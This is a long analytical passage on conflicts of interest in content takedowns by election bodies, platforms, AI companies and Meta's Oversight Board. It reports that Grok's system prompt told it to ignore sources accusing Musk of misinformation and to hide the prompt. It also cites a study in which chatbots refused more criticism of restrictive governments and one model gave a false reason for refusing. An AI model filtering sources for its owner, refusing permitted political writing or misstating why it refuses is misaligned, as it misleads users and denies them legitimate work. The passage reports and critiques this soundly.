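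The commission asked for the deletion of 388 deepfakes during the 2024 general election and 10,510 during the 2025 presidential election. By 27 May 2026, a week before local elections, it had made 10,319 requests, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*. The number of requests depends on how hard staff look for fakes as well as how many people make, so the 27-fold rise from 2024 to 2025 may not match the growth in fakes.

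*Around 10,000 Illegal Online Election Posts Left in Plain Sight*, in the Asia Business Daily, reports figures for four elections between 2022 and 2025 obtained by Jung Heeyong, an opposition member of parliament. Election commission staff detected 251,379 unlawful posts. About 70 per cent broke a ban on publishing opinion poll results, and only 4 per cent were deepfakes. Despite the commission's requests to remove them, 11,105 posts were still up, some after nearly four years.

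Jung considers these unfulfilled requests a threat to fair elections. Companies may have had good reason to refuse some of them, and the figures don't separate refusal from neglect. The delays are more worrying. Korean platforms took an average of 3.5 days to delete a post and foreign platforms took 13.6 days, so a deepfake posted on a foreign platform in the last week of the campaign could easily stay up until after it ended. The published categories cover polls, candidates, deepfakes, false information and insults based on region or gender. About 13,000 posts fall outside them, and some of those may have been about the commission.

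#### The ballot shortage of June 2026

On 3 June, ballots ran out at 50 of roughly 14,300 polling stations, and officials suspended voting at 22 of them. Some people never got to vote. The commission's chair resigned, and President Lee Jae-myung ordered an investigation. In *From 130% Turnout to Chinese Interference*, Ho and Chen (2026) traced the rumours that followed as far as Taiwan, where posts claimed turnout had reached 130 per cent. Turnout was 61 per cent, according to the commission's data. The rumour seems to have come from a quirk of early voting, when a small district can temporarily record more ballots than it has residents. Officials had already explained this publicly.

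Police in Daegu booked a man in his forties over a different rumour, according to Herald Business. He was accused of claiming in YouTube videos that commission officials had put on police uniforms to slip away from a protest. The police relied on the Framework Act on Telecommunications, which also contained the "false communication" offence that the Constitutional Court struck down in 2010. The claim also involved the police, so they had a stake in the case. There is no public sign that the commission asked for the case or sought the removal of claims about its own conduct.

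Later events suggest that such removals would have been a mistake. By 24 July, a joint investigation team had found signs that commission staff had entered false turnout figures and transferred inflated voter counts to other districts (Financial News, *Joint Investigation Headquarters Detects Suspicious False Vote-Turnout Entries*, 2026). Police were also investigating whether officials in Jeonbuk province had covered up an error involving more than 1,000 votes and certified the winners anyway (SBS Star, *Jeonbuk Election Commission Under Investigation for Allegedly Covering Up Missing 1,000+ Votes*, 2026).

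Both were still allegations at that stage, and a turnout of 130 per cent is absurd either way. But in early June, a post accusing staff of adjusting turnout figures would have looked like another conspiracy theory. A commission with the power to judge such posts would have checked the accusation against its own turnout figures, even though those figures were in doubt.

### Britain's detection pilot

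From April to June 2026, around elections in England, Scotland and Wales, the UK's Electoral Commission ran a pilot to find political deepfakes. It looked for clips that misled voters about the electoral process or falsely depicted candidates, and did not list criticism of itself as a target. AI tools gave each suspect item a confidence score, and a human analyst reviewed it before anyone acted. The Commission could then alert the candidate, refer the item to the police or ask a platform to remove it. When Eichler (2026) asked in *Fighting the Fakes* what happens if a platform refuses, the chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, said the Commission's role was "not to police platforms".

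The Commission had promised to share its findings after the May elections. In *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*, Ball (2026) reported some figures that Rangarajan gave in October on a panel at the Conservative Party conference. The tools analysed about three million posts and flagged 147. Staff found ten of them "really quite misleading" and referred them to the social media companies or the police.

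Analysts set aside 137 of the 147 items, or 93 per cent. Some may have been genuine deepfakes too trivial to pursue, so 93 per cent is not the software's error rate. It does give an idea of what platforms might take down if they had to remove everything a machine flagged. The figures don't show how many deepfakes the tools missed, which a full evaluation would need to estimate.

Rangarajan wants the Commission to warn candidates within three hours of a deepfake appearing, because he thinks a clip can go viral in that time. India also sets a three-hour limit, but for platforms to act on the content. A mistaken flag would waste a candidate's time under the British plan, but it may suppress a lawful post under the Indian rule.

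The Commission is independent of the government, but its partner in the pilot was an innovation unit within the Home Office, a ministry whose head belongs to a party that contests the elections. This matters little while Commission staff review every item and can only request removal, but it would matter more if the Commission could compel it. In January the Commission was seeking legally enforceable takedown powers, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026), a university project summarising a Guardian report. By October, Rangarajan doubted whether the Commission was the right body for large-scale monitoring and thought others could do it better.

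*Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that ministers rejected a ban because they saw no "reliable" way to tell what is real online. This objection is weaker than it sounds for much of what the pilot covered. In October 2025 a fake video showed the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to Reform UK. He reported it to the Metropolitan Police, who found that it didn't meet the legal test for a crime. People could learn that Freeman had not defected without using a deepfake detector, and a law against inventing a candidate's defection or withdrawal need not mention AI.

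### A fake withdrawal in Ireland

On 21 October 2025, three days before Ireland's presidential election, a video imitating a bulletin by the national broadcaster, RTÉ, appeared on Facebook. In it, the front-runner, Catherine Connolly, seemed to announce her withdrawal, and a synthetic copy of a real correspondent said that Friday's vote was cancelled and that her rival would win automatically. Connolly could refute the fake withdrawal and the electoral commission could correct the false voting information, and neither correction concerned the commission's own reputation.

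Accounts of the response differ. According to the Irish Examiner's *Stopping deepfake videos from going viral is like 'whack-a-mole'*, Art O'Leary, the commission's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee that his staff spotted the video at 10.30 pm and contacted Meta before midnight, and that the account was suspended by the time people got up. He also said they had caught the video within minutes of its going online. The Irish Times reported in *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025) that the video stayed up for almost 12 hours and drew nearly 30,000 views, and that Meta removed the account after another newspaper contacted it.

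If O'Leary is right about when the video appeared and The Irish Times is right about how long it lasted, Meta removed it at about ten in the morning. Either the commission or the newspaper may have prompted Meta to act. The video remained on X after Meta removed it, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'*.

The commission has no authority to order a removal. The Electoral Reform Act 2022 includes powers to compel platforms, but the government has not brought them into force because of concerns at the European Commission. The Journal reported that Technology Ireland, a lobby group that represents several platforms, had argued to Brussels that no member state should legislate on matters the EU's Digital Services Act already covers. Ireland's media regulator also contacted the platforms about the video. RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'* reports that its chairperson,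 Jeremy Godfrey, said its role was "not to ask for it be taken down" but to find out whether the companies had responded properly. Unlike India, Ireland therefore has one body that complains and another that examines how the platform handled the complaint.

Requests without legal force often fail, though. During the same campaign, EDMO Ireland, a hub of the European Digital Media Observatory, flagged content that seemed to break platforms' own rules. According to its *New report examines if tech companies acted* (2026), the companies acted on half of everything its researchers reported, but on only 13 of the 85 items flagged as electoral disinformation. The companies may have disagreed with the researchers about some of the other 72. They removed or geographically restricted every illegal item, which suggests that they respond more to a clear legal prohibition than to a complaint.

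### Australia's register of false claims

The Australian Electoral Commission publishes a register of false claims it has found about elections, with a correction for each and the action it took. When the register launched in March 2022, the commissioner, Tom Rogers, warned anyone spreading incorrect information about the commission's processes that "we'll correct you", according to the commission's *AEC launches disinformation register ahead of 2022 poll* (2022). The commission openly acknowledges its own interest, calling the register part of its "Reputation Management Strategy" in its *Disinformation Register*.

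The Australian Electoral Commission's register covered nine claims for the 2025 federal election, most of which the commission answered with social media replies, videos and interviews. The commission recorded only one referral to a platform, for false voting information in a TikTok item. The item encouraged people to cast a supposed "vote of no confidence" by writing a message on the ballot paper instead of numbering the candidates, on the theory that enough such papers could force a new election. Anyone who followed the advice would have cast an invalid vote. The commission rebutted accusations against itself without referring them to a platform, and they stayed up.

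Some of those accusations were serious. Four days after polling day, a Facebook post claimed that six million ballots had gone missing, and the commission pointed readers to its published count. Another claim used a video supposedly showing an official rubbing out votes. The footage came from a 2023 state election run by a different commission, which had explained that the official was completing paperwork. Maley notes that Australians vote on paper and that candidates can send scrutineers to watch the count. A commission's rebuttals are more credible when these observers could contradict them.

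The commission chooses which claims go in the register, and because the register lists only falsehoods, it omits cases where critics turned out to be right. Corrections also spread poorly. After the Korean election, Ho and Chen found that a post about a "fake" policeman had received nearly 45,000 likes in Taiwan, and that many people who saw the video never saw the clarification. Even so, an oversensitive commission can do little damage with a register, because readers can still see the claims.

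The commission's officials don't want a wider role. Jeff Pope, then acting commissioner, told a parliamentary hearing that judging the truth of campaign material would make them look biased, according to AAP's *Let voters be the judge on election lies*.

### Knowing the facts and having only days

Election bodies can defend a power to remove content by arguing that they know the facts best and have only days to act. This argument is convincing for false voting information, because the body's own notices establish what is correct.

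An election body's knowledge is a poor reason to let it judge criticism of itself, because critics often accuse officials of hiding what they know. If the police are right about Jeonbuk, the people who knew most about the missing votes were concealing them.

The deadline also matters less for criticism. Many accusations against election bodies appear after voting is over, as the Korean turnout rumours and the Australian claim about six million ballots did, so a day's delay in acting on them deprives nobody of a vote. Accusations can still bring crowds onto the streets, but police can act against threats and violence without anyone ruling on whether the election was fair. A false claim before polling day that the electoral roll is rigged is a harder case, because it might persuade people to stay at home. An election body can answer that claim at once, when the press is most likely to report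 its reply.

A lapsed 2024 Australian bill would have set up a panel to rule on misleading political advertising within two days, or within 24 hours for complaints made on polling day or the two days before it. Maley calls these deadlines "manifestly absurd" because even simple complaints take longer to investigate properly. He also objects that the minister would have recommended most of the panel's members, with no bar on partisans. His objection to the deadlines applies equally to election officials. If a panel can't establish the truth of a disputed accusation in 24 hours, officials can't do it in three hours, unless their own records answer the question and nobody doubts those records.

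Even if false voting information could be removed quickly, a reviewer would still need to rule on removals in time for the election. On 13 April 2020, two days before South Korea's parliamentary vote, the election commission in Daejeon asked the operator of an online community for women to delete three items, citing a ban on demeaning people by region or gender. The operator treated the request as an official act and sued to have it cancelled. The Supreme Court of Korea's *2023두39601 정보 삭제 요청 처분 취소* (2025) overturned the ruling against the operator and sent the case back to the lower court, five years and eight months after the election.

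## Platforms and AI companies judging content that affects them

The operator of the Korean online community was unusual in taking an official request to court. Most platforms settle such matters themselves, through departments usually called trust and safety, whose staff write and enforce the rules on what users may post. Most of the content they handle has nothing to do with the company. A conflict of interest arises when the content concerns the company, its owner or its products, or when someone the company depends on wants it removed.

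### How a trust and safety team decides

Software compares uploads with databases of known illegal images and scores other posts for likely breaches, while users, officials and outside groups report what they notice. A moderator or a program then checks whether the post breaks a policy, such as a ban on impersonation. If it does, the company can remove the post, label it, show it to fewer people, block it in one country or suspend the account. The user can appeal, and the same company reconsiders the case. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to offer such appeals and forbids them to let software alone decide the appeal.

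When a company moderates posts on its own platform, it investigates the post, decides whether it breaks the rules, enforces the decision and handles the first appeal. It has usually written the rules too, and if its own software finds the post, it is also the complainant. Stieffatre's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* reports a European Commission finding that 99 per cent of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms, rather than removing content that someone had reported as illegal.

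Even where a statute applies, companies may have to interpret it. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, says that platforms are legally responsible for deciding whether content breaks UK law, and that it doesn't tell them which posts to take down. Parliament deliberately gave companies this job, and for most posts the arrangement is harmless. But companies' own interests can distort their decisions in at least three situations, and not always in the same direction.

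| The company's stake | Example | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| The content is about the company or its owner | Sources accusing Elon Musk of spreading misinformation | Suppressing too much |
| The company's own AI tool made the content | Sexualised images made with Grok | Finding too little harm |
| Removing or refusing the content pleases a government or advertiser | A flyer criticising a foreign ruler | Suppressing too much, for somebody else's benefit |

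### An instruction to ignore criticism of the owner

xAI, a company Elon Musk founded, develops the chatbot Grok, which is built into X, the social platform he owns. Like most chatbots, Grok follows a system prompt, a set of instructions the developer places before the user's question. In February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, a user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of its system prompt. According to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*, the prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation."

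Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the instruction and said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", that Musk was not involved, and that the company reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out.

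Even if all of this is true, the conflict of interest remains. An employee who wants to help can shield the owner without being told to, just as students in the mock trials adopted the views of a side they had been assigned an hour earlier. The explanation also implies that one person could change what Grok told users about Musk without anyone else's approval.

Babuschkin argued that the system was "working as it should" because xAI kept its prompts open. Outsiders caught the problem quickly. But the prompt also told Grok never to display the prompt itself, which he called a precaution against its appearing in answers by accident, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). In May 2025 Grok began to bring up a supposed genocide of white people in unrelated conversations. Users again noticed first and the company again blamed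 an unauthorised employee, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing “white genocide” into conversations*. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, only after this second incident.

An instruction like this is harder to contest than a takedown. The critical articles stayed online, so their publishers received no notice and had nothing to appeal. People who asked Grok about misinformation got answers that drew on other sources. The filter was crude, and Walls briefly got around it. If a company trained the same preference into the model, there would be no instruction in the prompt for anyone to find.

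### Images made with the company's own tool

All X users gained access to Grok's tools for generating and editing images in December 2025, according to a lawsuit Virginia filed a year later. People found that they could have Grok undress the person in a photograph they submitted. LexisNexis (2026) relays an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok made three million sexualised images of women and children in a matter of days. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) draws on the group's research for its figure of at least 23,000 images of children. Both figures are outsiders' estimates, since only the companies hold the full records.

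X hosted sexual deepfakes made with Grok, its sister company's tool, and X's staff had to judge them. According to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), X first responded publicly that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. That is a fair rule for users, but it places the fault with them, whereas a finding that Grok had produced illegal images in bulk would have implicated Musk's own product.

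#### A stake in finding no harm

The earlier numerical model can show this bias too, with the direction reversed. Suppose the company feels the whole of the speaker's loss *L* when it removes a legitimate post, but only a share *h* of the harm *H* when it leaves up a harmful one. Suppose it also gains *G* from every image that stays up, in traffic or in not having to admit a fault. Leaving an image up then costs the company *phH* − *G*, removing it costs (1 − *p*)*L*, and the company removes it when

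*p* > (*L* + *G*) / (*L* + *hH*).

In this invented example, *L* and *H* are 10 as before, *h* is 0.5 and *G* is 2, so the company's threshold is 12/15, or 0.8, compared with 0.5 for an impartial judge. Out of 100 posts, the company removes 20, including two legitimate ones, and leaves up 32 harmful ones. The total loss is 340, the same as the injured institution caused with its threshold of 0.2, but here it falls mostly on the people in the images instead of on people who post.

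The model fits borderline pictures, such as a real woman put into a bikini, better than it fits images of child abuse, which should clear any threshold for removal. A reluctance to remove close calls cannot explain those cases, where the more important decision was what to look for. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their own services every year. Vergnolle studied X's three reports and found that none mentioned Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". The reports treated the protection of minors mostly as a matter of checking users' ages, which would not stop an adult from asking Grok to undress a child.

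#### What the regulators did

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026, gave it until 9 January to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. By 15 January, X said it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. The European Commission opened proceedings on 26 January to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

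Outside pressure seems to have produced a quick but incomplete response. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit AI material still on the platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reports findings that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

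A formal judgment has taken much longer. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case was still open on 14 October, nine months after it began, and Ofcom had not decided whether X broke the law. By then Ofcom had found that some unverified accounts could reach pornography behind X's age checks, and X had fixed the fault. Ofcom then set aside its questions about children's access to pornography to concentrate on illegal content. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In February, Ofcom (2026) acknowledged that the Online Safety Act has limitations where AI chatbots are concerned. Vergnolle describes the Commission's inquiry as unfinished in December.

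*States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon sued under their consumer protection laws on 23 November. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users. SpaceXSI, the SpaceX subsidiary that now runs Musk's AI business, replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse its AI tool, and that it reports offenders to the police. *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children* (Willis, 2026) reports that New Mexico sued Musk himself, xAI and SpaceX on 1 December. If these cases reach trial, a judge or jury will have to decide how much blame belongs to users and how much to the product's design, a question the company could hardly judge neutrally.

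### The 48-hour rule in the United States

Regulators and attorneys general examine systems, but a woman who wants one picture taken down today can go directly to the platform under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. President Trump signed the Act in May 2025. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that carry users' posts have had to run a process for people to report intimate images of themselves published without their consent. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Act covers AI fakes that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real picture. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces these requirements.

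Once X has a valid notice about an image made with Grok, it is not allowed to weigh the distress of the person depicted against the tool's popularity, which leaves less of the judgment to the company.

The process has few safeguards against false notices. The complainant must sign the notice, give enough information for the platform to find the image, state a good-faith belief that it was published without consent, and supply contact details. American copyright law, which has a similar notice procedure, also lets the uploader send a counter-notice and makes people liable for knowingly false claims. Congress put neither protection into the 48-hour process, but it did shield platforms that remove an image in good faith, even if the image later proves lawful. A platform that is unsure about a notice therefore has a strong incentive to comply, as does a company with three hours to answer the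 Kerala police.

A minister or chief executive can use the removal process, but an institution cannot use it on its own behalf, because the image must show an identifiable individual. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law himself, claiming that nobody was treated worse online. Most mockery of a president involves no intimate image and so falls outside the Act, but this protects the person who posted it only if someone at the platform looks at the picture before removing it.

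### Refusals to criticise governments

A chatbot's refusal to write something is also a content decision, made before the content exists. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten language models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI to see whether such decisions favour governments. Meta set up the Board to review its moderation decisions, but had no part in the research.

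In March 2026 the researchers put seven requests to each model. Two asked for political criticism in the form of a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, for example on whether a leader had done a good job, and two asked for a justification or a satire of violence. Of the ten jurisdictions covered, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey enforce laws against criticising the authorities, and Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US do not. For each jurisdiction, the requests targeted in turn a named leader, an office, an institution and the government generally. The researchers sent every request five times, from Australia, and collected 13,524 answers. They counted a flattering or neutral flyer as a refusal. Their automatic sorting matched the hand labels on 97 per cent of a 390-answer sample.

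| Request | Refused, permissive jurisdictions | Refused, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Flyer or limerick criticising the authorities | 14% | 34% |
| Yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Justification or satire of violence | 94% | 92% |

The models were equally cautious about opinions and violence in both groups of countries, so the gap in the first row does not come from a general wariness about restrictive states. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between AI models, jurisdictions and targets, the odds of refusal were 8.6 times higher for the restrictive group. The interval around that estimate is wide, from under 3 to 27, as one might expect with only ten jurisdictions.

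The models sometimes gave false reasons for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write a flyer against Xi Jinping on all five attempts, sometimes saying that it could not target any political leader, but it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump. A user who asked only about Xi would have thought the rule was real.

None of this shows that a government asked for the refusals. The models could have learned the pattern from their training data or from later training meant to make them cautious, and the Oversight Board states that it cannot determine the cause. Censorship laws may not explain everything, since Taiwan has strong protections for speech and still had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. Some of the caution also looked like concern for the user. When models advised against protesting in restrictive jurisdictions, they mentioned risk in 133 of 232 cases, compared with 18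 of 145 in permissive ones. That concern makes more sense for a protester in Riyadh than for one in Brisbane, but the models could not determine where the user was.

The results for DeepSeek come closest to showing that a company's interests affect its models' answers, because the company is Chinese. Its two models always answered that there were no good reasons to protest against the Chinese authorities. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, gave favourable answers to 84 per cent of the opinion questions it answered about China and 2 per cent of those about Turkey, although both countries punish criticism. Showing that an official had required this would take further evidence, such as a written demand or an internal policy.

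The study was also limited to English and a handful of prompts. The researchers accessed the models through developer interfaces with the cloud providers' extra safety filters turned off, so ordinary chatbot users may see different rates. They also didn't ask any model to criticise the company that made it. Adding this would be easy and would test for the kind of shielding that users found in Grok's prompt.

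### What the appeal figures measure

The best evidence of how often platforms get ordinary decisions wrong comes from their own appeals. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that EU users contested 165 million moderation decisions directly with the platforms over two years, and that the platforms reversed about 30 per cent of them, nearly 50 million. Some reversals may reflect new information or a change of policy, but companies evidently make a very large number of mistakes and correct many of them when users complain.

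The 30 per cent covers only decisions that users chose to contest, so it is not an error rate. Two platforms might each remove 10,000 posts, the first wrongly in 500 cases and the second in 2,000. The second platform's appeal form is hard to find, so 300 wronged users appeal on each platform and win. On each, another 700 people appeal against correct removals and lose. Both platforms then report a reversal rate of 30 per cent, though the second wrongly removed four times as many posts. The appeals Pingen describes are also against removals, suspensions and reduced visibility, so such a figure reflects few cases of the opposite mistake, leaving up an image that should have come down.

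The reversal rate on appeal is even less useful for detecting conflicts of interest. A reviewer who protected the company would reject appeals from its critics, lowering the reversal rate for those posts, but the rate would also be low if moderators had judged the posts correctly the first time. Telling the two apart would require separate figures for posts about the company and a sample of the same posts judged by people with no stake. The EU's out-of-court dispute bodies could supply part of that comparison if they recorded which disputes concerned the platform itself.

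### The companies' reasons for deciding themselves

Companies' most obvious defence is scale. Even the contested decisions, about 226,000 a day, are more than any court could hear. That is a good reason for companies to make first decisions and probably to hear most appeals, but a weaker one for giving them the last word on posts in which they have a stake, which are likely a small part of the total. However, somebody would have to identify those posts. The obvious candidate is the company, which might leave some out, as X left Grok out of three successive risk reports.

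Platforms and AI companies can also claim to act quickly, with more justification than a ministry can. An outsider can order the removal of an image, but only the toolmaker can stop the tool from producing more, as was the case in January 2026. X announced its measures ten days after Ofcom first contacted it, so it was able to act quickly, and its interest in the tool may be one reason it did not act sooner.

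The third defence is that a private company may set its own rules. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) a majority of the US Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to include in its main feed as the platform's own expression, much like a newspaper's choice of articles. A newspaper may decline to print attacks on its proprietor, and by the same reasoning xAI could build a chatbot that never criticised Musk. But Musk had promoted Grok as a "maximally truth-seeking AI", so people who relied on its answers had reason to think nobody had filtered the sources in his favour. If xAI had announced the instruction, users could have allowed for it.

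The right to choose what to publish is a weaker defence for X over the images, because that right does not let a company decide whether its own product broke the law. The defence is weaker still when a company removes a post because it fears a minister, since the company is then applying the minister's rule and presenting it as its own.

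## Independence and Meta's Oversight Board

A company with a stake in a decision can let someone else make it. Meta did this in 2020, when its Oversight Board began reviewing disputed posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta must obey the Board's rulings on individual posts. But Meta founded the Board and pays for it, so people have doubted its independence from the start.

Almost any body can call itself independent. Seven questions make that claim easier to check, whether the body is a court, a police unit or a private panel.

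| Question | What a bad answer allows |
|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the adjudicator? | A party replaces an adjudicator who rules against it |
| Who pays? | A party cuts the budget after an unwelcome ruling |
| Who chooses the cases? | A party submits only the cases it expects to win |
| Who holds the evidence? | A party decides what the adjudicator sees |
| Do the rulings bind? | The loser carries on as before |
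| How long do they take? | The ruling comes after the content has done its damage, or after its audience has moved on |
| Who may complain? | The person who bears the loss never gets a hearing |

The questions about binding force, speed and access concern usefulness as much as independence. They matter because an impartial body that rules too late, or that ordinary users cannot reach, leaves the interested party's decision in place. The Kerala cyber police acted very quickly but did badly on almost all the other criteria.

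### A legal test of separation

In a case about phone records, European judges ruled on how independent a reviewer must be from the parties. An Estonian court had sentenced a defendant, H. K., to two years in prison for theft and other crimes, relying partly on communications data, which shows whom people contact and where they are. Estonian law let the public prosecutor's office authorise investigators to obtain such data, and Estonia's Supreme Court asked the European judges whether that office was independent enough to do so.

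The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-746/18 H. K. v Prokuratuur* (2021) held that Estonian prosecutors were not independent enough to authorise access to communications data, because they directed investigations and brought the cases to court. The judges did not need to find that any prosecutor had acted unfairly. A court or an independent administrative body must review a request for the data beforehand or, in urgent cases, within a short time afterwards. The reviewer must be a third party in relation to the authority making the request, take no part in the investigation, and be neutral between the parties.

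The ruling concerns privacy and does not govern takedowns, but its standard is stricter than anything in the Indian notice system. The Kerala cyber police would fail every part of it, because they acted on the complainant's instructions and both investigated and judged the posts. The senior official who reviews a police force's notices each month would also fail every part.

### Members and money

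Every case before the Oversight Board challenges something Meta did, so the Board has to be independent of Meta. Under the Board's charter (2023), Meta chose the first co-chairs, then worked with them to choose the other original members. Meta now has less influence over membership. According to the Board's bylaws (2025), a committee of members finds candidates, the full Board votes on them, and the managers of the company that runs the Board's affairs formally appoint them. Members serve three-year terms, up to nine years in total, and the managers automatically renew anyone who has done the work their contract requires. A member can be removed only for breaching the code of conduct, and only if two-thirds of the other members vote for removal and the managers and trustees approve it. The charter bars the trustees from removing a member over a content decision.

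The weak points are in the governance structure above the Board's members. The managers answer to a trust, and Just Security's *Facebook Bylaws for Takedown Oversight Board* objected early on that the company would both fund the trust and appoint the people in it. The co-chairs became managers in 2025, which gave them a say over the budget. But co-chairs lead the committee that selects cases, and the managers can remove a co-chair from that post, though not from the Board, without a vote of the members. Meta can also veto changes to the charter, because under Facebook's *LLC Agreement* (2019) the trustees can amend it only if both the company and a majority of Board members consent. The same rule protects the Board, since Meta cannot rewrite the charter alone.

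Funding from Meta is the harder problem. Meta gave the trust that funds the Board $130 million in 2019 and later promised another $150 million. According to the Oversight Board, Meta cannot take this money back, and the trust can spend it only on the Board. In 2024 Meta added funds to keep the Board running through 2027. The chair of the trust describes a contribution of $30 million in the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report*, whereas *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (Rooprai, 2026) reports a commitment of at least $30 million a year for three years.

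In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly that year, had signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. The Board's staff were expecting layoffs. In late May, Paolo Carozza, one of the Board's co-chairs, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that new money would secure the Board's operations through 2028. He did not give the amount.

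Meta cannot take back an irrevocable payment to punish the Board for a ruling, but it can let the money run out. Courts have a similar weakness, because the state pays the judges who rule against it, but a government that closed its courts would break the constitution, while Meta would only be ending a voluntary programme. Board members have not obviously softened their criticism as 2028 approaches. In September 2026, months after the reports of cuts, the Board called Meta's deepfake rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*). The smaller budget may have more effect on how many cases the Board can hear than on what it says about them.

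### Half a million appeals and 65 decisions

People who posted something and people who reported it can appeal to the Board once they have exhausted Meta's own appeals. Meta can also refer cases. A committee of Board members chooses which cases to hear, and a majority of the full Board can override its choices.

In 2024 the Board received 558,235 appeals, a third more than the year before, and only eight of the cases came from Meta. It issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals. Members therefore have almost complete freedom to choose cases, but no user can count on a hearing. Of the decisions, 32 were standard decisions, which are full reviews, and two were expedited for urgent situations such as the violence after Venezuela's election. The other 31 were summary decisions, which the Board issues when Meta changes its mind after learning that the Board has selected the case, according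 to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*.

The annual report does not give an overturn rate, the share of reviewed decisions with which the reviewer disagreed. The summary decisions provide a minimum, because Meta reversed its original position in at least 31 of 65 cases, or 48 per cent. That figure mainly reflects the committee's preference for difficult and important cases, though it would be alarming in a random sample. It cannot be compared with the 30 per cent of contested decisions that platforms reverse in the EU. Meta's own staff corrected some mistakes just by taking a second look, which users had failed to get through the ordinary appeal.

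Access to the Board is also uneven. Users in the United States and Canada submitted 33 per cent of appeals in 2024 and those in Europe 25 per cent, compared with 7 per cent from Central and South Asia and 3 per cent from sub-Saharan Africa. The bylaws limit review where Meta has legal obligations, so the Board may be unable to review a post that Meta blocked on a police notice. A journalist in Kerala might therefore be unable to turn to the Board when the conflict of interest was greatest.

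Meta holds nearly all of the evidence, so the Board depends on Meta's answers to its questions. It can check some claims with the Meta Content Library, a research tool for searching public posts. The Board's staff used the library to measure the effect of one recommendation, that Meta stop removing most posts containing the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr". They found a 19.5 per cent rise in daily posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views.

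### The video of damage in Haifa

In a case from the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the Board achieved more through its questions than through its ruling. On 15 June, two days into the war, a Facebook page with 161,000 followers that claimed to be a news source posted a video of ruined buildings, labelled "Live now" and with the name of the Israeli city of Haifa. The video was almost certainly AI-generated, and the news agency AFP had already identified what seems to be the same footage as fake. The person who posted it was in the Philippines, and the post received more than 700,000 views.

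Six users reported the post a total of nine times. According to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, Meta's software sent none of the reports to a human reviewer. Another program put the post in a queue for outside fact-checkers, who did not review it.

Meta said it left the video up because it did not contribute to a risk of imminent physical harm, which is the threshold for removal. The Board agreed, but disagreed with Meta about labels. Meta could label AI images automatically, but for video it relied on users to disclose that they had used AI. Only its in-house policy staff could attach the stronger "High Risk AI" label, and they did not look at the post until the Board selected the case. They then decided that too much time had passed for a label to matter.

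Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) dates the Board's selection of the case to 18 November, 156 days after the post. The Board ruled in early 2026 that Meta should have applied the label, but by then the video had been deleted. The Board had noticed signs of deception and asked Meta who was behind the page. Meta investigated and permanently disabled three accounts for faking identity and engagement, which also removed the page and the video. The page had been eligible to earn money through one of Meta's programmes. Meta had not investigated the accounts on its own initiative, even though it had activated its crisis procedures for the war.

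This case also raises doubts about whether governments are natural judges of AI content. During the same war, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran. The attack was real, but forensic analysts later judged the video likely to be AI-generated.

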